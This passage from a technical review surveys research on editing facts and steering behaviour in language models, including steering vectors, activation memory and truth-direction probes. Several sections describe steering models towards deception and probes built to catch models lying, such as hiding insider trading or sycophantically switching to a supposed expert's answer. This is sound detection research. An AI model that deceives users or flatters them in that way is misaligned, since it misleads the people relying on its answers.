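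| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother, who should stay the same | 37.6 |

The last figure is close to the 41.1 that Liu and colleagues later found with different questions and scoring. The remaining tests check whether the new fact carries over to other names for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, and whether the model still lists his existing siblings after the edit. Accuracy on other names was at least 86.8% for every model and method. Averaged over all six tests, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts.

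ROME did better in larger models. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for random facts but only 5.5% for popular subjects, which have many more related facts to update. The old answer appeared in only 20.5% of a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA 7B. In 45%, the model avoided answering, for instance with "unknown", and in the rest it produced a wrong answer or unrelated text.

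Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the model with ROME. Cohen and colleagues began each question with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, and this method beat ROME by an average of 29 points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The models could therefore infer many of the fact's consequences when the prompt stated it.

The way models recall facts may explain why editing the weights is less effective than stating the new fact in the prompt. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the pattern of activity that serves as his key may not occur at any token. A question about the profession of Prince's sibling does mention him and produces the key, but the new sibling's name may emerge only in the upper layers, after the layers that would normally look up that person's profession. Text in the prompt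 avoids both problems because it passes through every layer and the model can attend to it at each later token. This explanation fits the results, but Cohen and colleagues did not test it.

All these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and most of them scored edits on short prompts with a known answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) uses a more practical test. It edits models to correct their wrong answers to questions from QAEdit, a real-world dataset, and then scores them as an ordinary question-answering benchmark would. Performance was worse than on the usual editing tests, and the paper reports "substantial limitations" in existing methods under these conditions and severe problems in how earlier work had evaluated them. High scores on CounterFact are good evidence that a rank-one edit can change one association, but they don't reliably predict how often the edited model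 will answer real questions correctly.

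## Experiments that steer traits and facts side by side

Most of the evidence so far on steering behaviour and editing facts comes from separate studies, usually with different methods, models and measures of success, so the contrast between traits and facts could come from the methods. A fairer comparison would apply the same kind of vector to both in one model. Two studies come close, although neither tries to change a fact the model learned in training.

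### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, persona archetypes such as a pirate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and matters of style such as capital letters. They built each vector in the same way as a persona vector and added it at layer 15. For comparison, they also told the model in the prompt which role to play. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the replies showed the target, from 0 to 100:

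| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositional targets from propositional ones. A disposition such as neuroticism affects how a model says almost anything, so adding a constant vector can strengthen it. Impersonating Marie Curie also requires facts, such as that she discovered radium. They argue that a "Marie Curie vector" changes the style of a reply without retrieving her biography. Prompting scored 89.1, so the model evidently had enough information to play these roles, but steering did not retrieve it.

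Impersonation is a poor measure of factual knowledge, though. A reply can be accurate about Curie's life without sounding like her, or sound like her and get the facts wrong, and a single impersonation score can't separate accuracy from style. The experiment didn't include questions about what Curie discovered or attempts to change the model's answers. Steering also worked less well for persona archetypes, even though playing a pirate, for example, depends more on vocabulary than on factual knowledge. Perhaps steering has trouble with any role that combines many different features.

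The ranking also depends on steering strength. When Bas and Novak searched over strengths, persona archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits and misaligned behaviours, the reverse of the order in the table. Public figures did worst in both comparisons.

Even where steering matched prompting on the trait, its replies were worse overall. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted ones. All the steering results come from one model and one layer, and facts may respond better at a different layer. Bas and Novak also acknowledge that an AI judge may give caricature higher scores, which would favour exaggerated traits over subtle impersonation.

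### Storing a conversation as a steering vector

A more direct test comes from work on memory for agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, stored an agent's skills as steering vectors. They compared activations from good and bad behaviour in past attempts and added the difference when the agent faced a similar task. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3, close to the 37.9 it scored with written workflows. Using vectors and workflows together gave 41.9. They kept facts about the user as text because they assumed that facts don't belong in activations.

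Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested that assumption on two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. In the first session, a user makes a statement such as "My dog's name is Pepper", followed by an ordinary remark. The model processes the remark with and without the statement before it, and the memory stores the average difference over the remark's tokens:

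Δ = Σₜ wₜ (hₜ with the statement − hₜ without it)

The weights wₜ sum to 1. Each shift Δ gets a key, a vector that describes the topic of the conversation. In a later session, which no longer contains the statement, the system compares the current topic with the stored keys. If the match is close enough, it changes the residual stream at three late layers:

h′ = h + αMq

Here q is the key for the current conversation, and M works like the toy memory for France and Japan, with the stored shifts as its values.

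The test had 41 items: 15 broad preferences or circumstances, such as being vegetarian or an early riser; eight dislikes; six narrower preferences, such as a favourite genre; and 12 facts, such as a pet's name or the user's job. The keys kept the memory from changing about 98% of replies to 50 unrelated prompts, which were identical, token for token, to replies without the memory. The memory switching on in the wrong conversations therefore can't explain the problems that followed.

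Steering worked very poorly for facts. On prompts that needed the fact without asking for it, such as a request for a short birthday message to the user's sister, the 2B model used the fact correctly in a coherent reply 15% of the time at the best strength, and the 9B model 12%. With the fact in the prompt, the figures were 96% and 98%. Doubling the strength made both models mention the fact far more often, but mostly in repetitive loops. Asked for the dog's name, the 9B model produced "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" and kept repeating the name. At lower strengths, the models usually replied that they didn't know.

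The memory also failed when a reply required using the fact instead of saying it. Jumle asked balanced yes/no questions, such as whether the dog was called Pepper and whether it was called Max. Without the memory, the models answered "No" to everything and scored 50%, compared with 94% when the fact was in the prompt. With the memory, they scored no higher than 50% at any strength. In the 9B model, a strong memory made "Yes" more likely whether or not it was correct.

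Broad preferences did better, but only within a narrow range of strengths. A judge model scored each reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user's preference, −1 if they went against it, and 0 if they did neither or the reply was incoherent. At α = 1, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 in the 2B model and 0.11 in the 9B model. Stating the preference in the prompt raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. At α = 2, the judge rated 61% of the 2B model's replies and 41% of the 9B model's as incoherent, and the gain was no longer clearly above zero.

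Before running the experiment, Jumle set the conditions for accepting the claim that broad preferences transfer. The memory had to produce a gain at both strengths and clearly beat every control, including a random vector of the same length. The claim failed on both models. It later passed under a majority vote of three judges from other model families, but this is weak support because none of the three upheld the claim on its own. One of them had also failed a basic check, since the relevant word was missing from nearly half of the replies it credited with using a fact. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that facts fail to transfer than that preferences succeed.

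The memory's effect also varied a lot between preferences. It was strong for vegetarians and early risers, but there was no effect for people with coeliac disease or lactose intolerance. The narrower preferences barely changed at any strength.

Dislikes revealed a different problem, because the memory could turn them into likes. For preferences, Jumle normally subtracted the activations for an opposite statement, so "I can't stand jazz music" was paired with "I'm a huge jazz fan". If the effect of each statement is roughly a topic plus an attitude, the subtraction leaves only the attitude:

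(jazz + dislike) − (jazz + like) = dislike − like

The alternative was to subtract an average over similar statements about rock, classical music and so on, which removes the attitude and leaves the topic:

(jazz + dislike) − (other genres + dislike) = jazz − other genres

Shifts built by subtracting the opposite statement moved recommendations away from what the user disliked, by 0.23 and 0.25 on the same scale, but shifts built by subtracting similar statements moved recommendations towards it, by 0.38 and 0.37. For example, the 9B model suggested Miles Davis and Chet Baker to the user who couldn't stand jazz. Subtracting nothing also moved recommendations towards what the user disliked, apparently because the topic was represented more strongly than the negation.

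### The fixed-average argument

Jumle explains why preferences should survive this kind of storage better than facts. The argument has four premises:

1. When a statement is in the prompt, attention recomputes its effect for each later question.
2. A stored shift is a fixed average of that effect, which the memory adds unchanged at every position where it is active.
3. Averaging keeps the part of the effect that is the same for every question and loses the part that varies.
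4. A fact matters for very few questions, whereas a broad preference pushes many answers the same way.

It follows that a stored shift can carry a broad preference but not a usable fact.

Suppose that having the dog's name in the prompt raises the score of "Pepper" by 6 when the user asks for the name and by 0 for two other questions about the dog. The average is 2. If the model needs a boost of 4 to say the name, adding the average isn't enough. Adding twice the average is enough, but it promotes "Pepper" on all three questions and continues to do so after the model has said the name. Now suppose that being vegetarian raises the score of meatless dishes by 5, 6 and 4 for three questions about food. The average is 5, which is close to the increase for each question.

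A patching experiment supports the first premise. Jumle gave two small Qwen models prompts that stated a dog's name and then asked for it, with "Pepper" in one version and "Rocky" in the other. Copying the activation at the name from the Pepper prompt into the Rocky prompt switched the answer completely, up to the late layers. Copying the activation at "dog" in the question had no effect. So the models read the name from where the user had stated it, and a later session would have no such position for them to read.

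The content of the stored shifts also fits the argument. Under the logit lens, the word for the fact ranked among the top ten tokens only in about the last sixth of the network. Halfway through, its median rank was about 70,000 out of some 248,000 tokens. The shift seems to push the model to say "Pepper" rather than provide information that earlier layers could combine with a question.

The argument is weaker as a claim about steering in general. Later layers are non-linear, so even a constant vector may not affect every question the same way. Adding the vector at every position was also a design choice. REMEDI, which adds its vector only at the token for a person, greatly improved a model's guesses about occupations, so information about an individual can work as a vector if it has a suitable form and is added in a suitable place. Jumle describes the argument as an interpretation that fits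 the results, not as a proof.

The comparison between facts and preferences also wasn't quite even, because Jumle subtracted an opposite statement when storing most preferences but nothing when storing facts. The results for dislikes show how much this choice can matter, although a fact such as a pet's name has no obvious opposite to subtract. The study was small, covering two models from one family, and no human checked the judges' labels.

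The facts in Jumle's experiments were new information about a user, which the models had never stored in their weights, so the results don't show what would happen to a stored answer such as "Paris". They do add to the earlier case for keyed edits by showing that a good key isn't enough. Jumle's memory had keys that reliably picked out the right conversation, but it still couldn't deliver a usable fact. Besides using a key, ROME optimises the value and inserts it at the subject, where later attention can read it.

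### Many behaviours also steer badly

If behaviours steered reliably and facts did not, a failure to steer would be good evidence that the target was a fact. But plenty of behaviours fail too. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personas and other behavioural tendencies, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured how far the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour:

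m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

They added the steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its normal length, and fitted a line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability. For instance, if m rises from 1 to 4 as the strength goes from 0 to 1.5, the slope is 2. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Slopes varied widely between questions within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. An average can hide this, because a vector can have a positive average effect even if it backfires on many questions. Some behaviours barely responded to steering. In many datasets, steering worked better when the target answer had a particular label, such as "B" or "Yes", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. The vectors had therefore picked up something besides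 the behaviour. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models. Both are meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, while a task vector is a residual-stream activation copied from a prompt with examples. In 20% of model–task combinations, function vectors with default settings recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the model achieved with five examples. That share rose to 52% after an extensive search for better settings. For task vectors, it was 35%.

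We can learn little about personality traits from these results, but they are relevant to facts. A vector for this task, like the country-to-capital direction, only has to supply the relation, and it did not do even that reliably. In one version of Mistral 7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until the researchers built it from 128 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512 heads, half of those available.

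The largest of these tests, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* by Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), produced 1.4 million steered replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. It covered 150 targets, from emojis and capital letters to topics and personas. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the target and still answered the prompt coherently. Success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on model and method. These rates appear to pool all the steering strengths tried, including many that were too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better. Formatting was the hardest kind of target, with success rates of 7% to 15%.

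This fits poorly with a simple division between dispositions and facts, because using capital letters requires no knowledge of the world. The fixed-average argument may explain the difficulty better. To write in capitals, a model must make a different change for each word, whereas double spacing requires much the same change every time. Bas and Novak found that steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't obviously cover emojis, where making the same change every time might be expected to work. Fan and colleagues show a failure in which the reply turned into a string of emojis.

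Some of the failures are predictable. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from the first few tokens of a reply to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. Its macro-F1 score was about 0.7 out of 1 on targets it hadn't seen in training. This score averages accuracy over the three outcomes, counting both false alarms and missed cases. Whether steering succeeds therefore seems to depend on conditions inside the model that researchers can measure but can't yet identify.

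### Choosing between a passage and memory

Answering a factual question can also involve choosing between two sources, and this choice is the same whatever the fact. If a prompt says that the capital of France is Lyon and then asks for the capital, the model can answer from the prompt or from its weights. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction that shifts this choice in four chat models.

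They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading a false passage. At the last token of the prompt, they computed a difference in means:

v = mean(h, question alone) − mean(h, passage and question)

Adding v at one layer moves the model towards its stored answer, and subtracting it moves the model towards the passage. On new questions from NQ-Swap, a dataset of such conflicts, the results were:

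| Model | Answers from memory, before and after adding v | Answers from the passage, before and after subtracting v |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

The same vector favours "Paris" in a question about France and a different stored answer in the next question, so it can't contain the answers. It changes where the model gets them. The choice of source can be the same for every question even though the facts differ, and under the fixed-average argument a target must be constant in this way to be steerable. In the Llama model, a direction learned from one kind of fact, such as people's religions, also affected choices about other kinds, such as the sports they played.

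The direction is less specific than its name suggests. Because Lou and colleagues compared prompts with and without a passage, v might partly represent the presence of extra text. To check, they built similar vectors from passages that agreed with the model's answer or were irrelevant. On the ParaConflict dataset, the original kind of vector raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%, while the vector from agreeing passages raised it to 72.6% and the one from irrelevant passages to 74.0%. Most of the effect on this dataset therefore didn't depend on a conflict.

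Transfer to other datasets was uneven too. With the direction and strength chosen on NQ-Swap, steering Llama towards memory raised the figure from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. When there was no passage to disagree with, adding v reduced accuracy on questions that the model had always answered correctly to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset. Lou and colleagues describe the direction as a useful means of control, not the complete mechanism by which the model chooses.

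### Steered outputs and internal states

A steered model may give the intended answer without having reached it in the usual way. It could have calculated the answer from a changed internal value, or the vector could just have pushed the output towards it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, devised a task in which these possibilities lead to different results.

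They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit, 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the text gave the current bit, they changed the activations to represent the opposite value without changing the text. If the text shows 1, the edited activations represent 0, and the next move flips the bit, then a model that works from the text will write 0 next, while a model that works from the edited value will write 1.

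The model followed the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. The same kind of edit in random directions succeeded only about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the next bit changed to match, so the edit had not simply forced a particular answer. A Mistral model gave similar results. In these models, later layers applied the correct operation to the edited value.

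Shih and colleagues then steered the Qwen model with a function vector, which produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples. The outputs resembled those of the earlier successful edit, with a somewhat lower success rate, but only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that edit had used to change the bit. Later layers may have converted some of the remainder into the same signal.

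They also tested function vectors on ordinary language tasks, using Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained scrambled examples, and steering was supposed to restore the correct task. As a benchmark, the researchers copied in the activations from a prompt with correct examples, at the last token of the prompt and in every layer from the chosen one onwards. These were the shares of the benchmark's effect that other interventions achieved:

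| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Adding the function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Adding the function vector at its effective strength | 54% | 82% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they can't have worked by recreating the activation that correct examples normally produce at that point. In Qwen, the vector for a different task had at least as much effect as the intended one when scaled to the same length, but in Llama only the intended vector worked well.

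These results cover one task, layer and token position per model, and the natural signal may be spread over several positions. The extreme vector lengths also don't necessarily apply to refusal, because the vector that Arditi and colleagues added is only as long as the gap between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under certain assumptions that a steered activation almost surely doesn't exactly match any that a prompt could produce, but it could still be close to a natural one.

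For facts, Cohen and colleagues' questions about the consequences of an edit serve a similar purpose, because a model that computes from the new fact should also draw new conclusions from it. ROME sometimes passed these tests. Jumle's yes/no questions also test this, since answering them requires comparing the stored name with the one in the question. The activation memory failed them completely.

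## Directions that mark statements as true or false

To answer a yes/no question, a model has to judge a statement rather than produce a name or a place. This judgement, like the decision to refuse, has the same two outcomes whatever the subject, so a single direction might represent it. Researchers have looked for a truth direction, along which activations for true and false statements separate.

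The activations for "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" should have similar components along a direction that marks statements as true or false, although the sentences state different facts. Pushing the activations for the first sentence towards the false end may make the model label it as false, but this can't specify another country for Paris.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers or on human labels. Models that learn to imitate people can repeat human mistakes, and people can't check every answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and relies on the fact that one version must be true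 and the other false.

CCS records the activation at the end of each version. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then converts the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimises

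loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to zero, so the probe can't minimise the loss by outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including questions about general knowledge, the sentiment of reviews and the endings of stories. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models, excluding one that had already trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, scored 67.2%, and a probe trained with the correct labels scored 83.7%. In GPT-J, the closest of the six to today's chat models, CCS scored only 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for the model's own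 answers and 50% for guessing.

Starting prompts with several wrongly answered questions had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still scored 83.8% on the same prompts. UnifiedQA's activations therefore contained correct answers that its output did not give, although this evidence comes from a single model.

However, a probe can minimise the CCS loss by detecting any property that exactly one version of each question has, whether or not that property is truth. If every question comes with a user's guess, for example, a probe that detects whether the answer matches the guess would output 1 for one version and 0 for the other. Its loss would be zero even if the user were always wrong. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as assuming that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the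 difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone. That assumption may not hold. Farquhar and colleagues had already criticised this kind of method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the ends doesn't change the loss. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one, so their evaluation used the correct answers to make that one choice.

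### Simple statements and their negations

Other researchers trained probes on statements with known truth values, which removes the problem of labels but not the risk of learning the wrong property. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had built to detect false statements, and found that the probes failed on sentences containing the word "not". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported similar problems with CCS. These probes might be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as how probable the text is.

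Marks and Tegmark designed datasets to separate truth from probability. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, and negated some of them. Negated statements can be probable but false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between truth and the log-probability of the text was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Marks and Tegmark also collected text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one.

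"The Geometry of Truth" used activation patching to find where Llama-2-13B represents whether a statement is true. The model was given some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and activations were copied in from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". As expected, patching the name of the city or the end of the prompt changed the answer. So did patching the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model has read the whole claim. The paper took the activations for its probes from there.

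In the larger models, the probes transferred well between topics. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements in Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, so the truth probes can't just have been detecting probable text.

Negation exposed a complication. In one layer of Llama-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction that separated their negations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that two properties are involved: truth, and a close association between words such as "Beijing" and "China". In a toy version, the first coordinate is truth and the second is association:

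| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Beijing is in China (true) | (1, 1) |
| Beijing is in Canada (false) | (−1, −1) |
| Beijing is not in Canada (true) | (1, −1) |
| Beijing is not in China (false) | (−1, 1) |

The difference between true and false is (2, 2) for the plain statements and (2, −2) for the negated ones, which is at right angles to it. A probe along (2, 2) gives both negated statements a score of zero, so it can't tell them apart. Averaged over all four statements, the difference is (2, 0), so a probe trained on all of them uses only the truth coordinate. In the real model, adding negated statements to the training data improved transfer, mostly to other negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) developed an account with two dimensions of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) credit this account with explaining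 the earlier failures on negation. The second dimension complicates the case for a truth direction but doesn't undermine it, because two dimensions are still very few.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way a model that learns only to predict text could come to separate truth from falsehood. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. In such data, a false statement such as "Chicago is in Canada" makes the next statement more likely to be false too, so recognising the error helps with prediction. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. In this toy setting, at least, the truth signal depended on the memorised facts.

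### Making a model call a false statement true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affected the model's output. They used prompts that asked Llama-2 to label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE, and added each direction to the activations at the end of a false statement or subtracted it at the end of a true one. With D for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

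effect = (D_pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, a push that raises it from −0.6 to 0.2 has an effect of 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. These are some of the results:

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
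|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

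The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy does not explain why their causal effects differed so much in the 13B model. Accuracy was also a poor guide to causal effect for the birth-year probes in Llama-2-7B. In the last row, a direction that classified truth badly still changed the labels. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true Spanish translations are also much more probable text, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability. Pushing the activations towards "probable" might therefore be enough to produce the label TRUE.

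This makes the Spanish test a weak way to distinguish truth from probability. The direction from cities and their negations gives better evidence, because many of the true statements used to find it were improbable text, and it outperformed the last row in every column. The evidence is still limited to labels. Nobody asked the model what the Spanish words meant after the push, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have translated them differently. The experiment also can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", another concern that Marks and Tegmark credit to Levinstein and Herrmann.

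Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and others introduced in 2023, shifts a model's activations along a truth direction while the model answers questions, in order to make the answers more truthful. Ying and colleagues list it among the methods that achieve this. However, Marks and Tegmark distinguish answering a question correctly from representing a statement as true. They also point out that the earlier work tested its interventions on the same kind of data that had produced the direction, whereas their own interventions had to work on a new topic. More truthful answers could come from a change in which statements the model represents as true, or only from a change in the answers it tends to produce.

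### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Later studies disagreed about how general truth directions are. Some found probes that worked across many topics, while others found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other. Ying and colleagues propose that both results can be correct, because a model may have some directions that work for nearly every kind of truth, some that work for only one, and many in between. A probe that fails to transfer may have learned a narrow direction from its training data even though a general one was also available.

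The researchers tested five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate the first four sets, with about 1,200 statements each, and removed poor examples by hand. The ethical set had 4,000 examples from an existing dataset. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

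The researchers scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on and also worked well on the other four kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical statements. Some probes also worked on benchmarks in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

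The probes failed almost completely on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the switch as a sycophantic lie. The model switched 8.5% of the time.

Calling these answers lies assumes that the model still represented its original answer as correct. It may have taken the expert's opinion as evidence and changed its judgement, in which case a probe that tracks the model's judgement should fail to detect a lie. The model switched more often when it had been less confident, which would fit either explanation. Restricting the dataset to questions that the model had first answered correctly gave much the same result, but the model could have changed its judgement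 on those questions too.

In the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements went against the instruction and counted as lies. A probe for literal truth should therefore score close to 0, and a probe for following the instruction close to 1. A score of 0.55 suggests the probes tracked neither reliably. Probes trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing their predictions would raise this to 0.72, so they had learned something about literal truth, but with the opposite sign.

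### One general direction or a sum of narrow ones

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, including the two kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues take this to confirm that general truth directions exist. They repeatedly trained a probe on all the data and erased its direction before training the next. This gave five directions, at right angles to one another, that each worked on every dataset. The accuracy of the first direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

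A direction like this could still combine separate signals. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation marks truth for empirical statements and is zero for ethical ones, while the second marks truth for ethical statements and is zero for empirical ones. A probe along (1, 1) then classifies both kinds perfectly, although they share no signal. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility and also warn that a probe trained on many kinds of lie may miss a new one, though they cite earlier work in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks.

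Experiments that erase directions show that different kinds of truth share some structure. When the researchers removed everything a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but some no longer transferred to certain kinds that such probes had handled well before the erasure. In a simplified model of the results, most of the shared structure came from directions common to three to six types of data. After erasing the shared directions, the researchers found directions that worked on one dataset but were close to chance on the rest.

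The angle between two truth directions says surprisingly little about whether they work on the same data. Activations vary along only a small number of axes (fewer than 100 out of 8,192 here), so most of a direction's entries have almost no effect on the probe's scores. Take two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and suppose that activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.0001 along the second. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, but the probes give almost identical scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

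cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

In the example, the weighted similarity is 0.995. Across the paper's datasets, it explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary similarity. This undercuts earlier claims that truth directions are unrelated because they are nearly at right angles. But the weighted similarity is less of an explanation than the 98% figure suggests, because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the second probe is almost always right on that data, the first probe's agreement with it is nearly the same as the first probe's accuracy.

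Training a model to be an assistant appears to make it represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, the same pattern appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probes' weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in representation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

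### Directions with little or no effect

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama 8B with both narrow and general truth directions. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding a direction at layer 15 changed the difference between the two log-probabilities:

change = [log P(correct) − log P(wrong)] after steering − [log P(correct) − log P(wrong)] before

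The narrow directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, although the paper describes the narrow directions as substantially better for steering. If the correct answer was four times as likely as the wrong one, the narrow directions would make it 4.2 times as likely and the general direction would make it 3.7 times as likely. The effects were larger where the model was already confident in the right answer (about 0.10 and −0.11) and minimal where it initially gave the wrong one a higher probability. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions change the model's confidence but don't reliably change its answers.

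The comparison also favoured the narrow directions, because many of them came from datasets of facts and the test consisted of factual questions, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The narrow direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The researchers compared truth directions with one another but not with random directions of the same length, which would be a useful check on such small effects. If a truth direction doesn't contain the answers, it should have only a small effect on these questions, which ask for a particular name or date.

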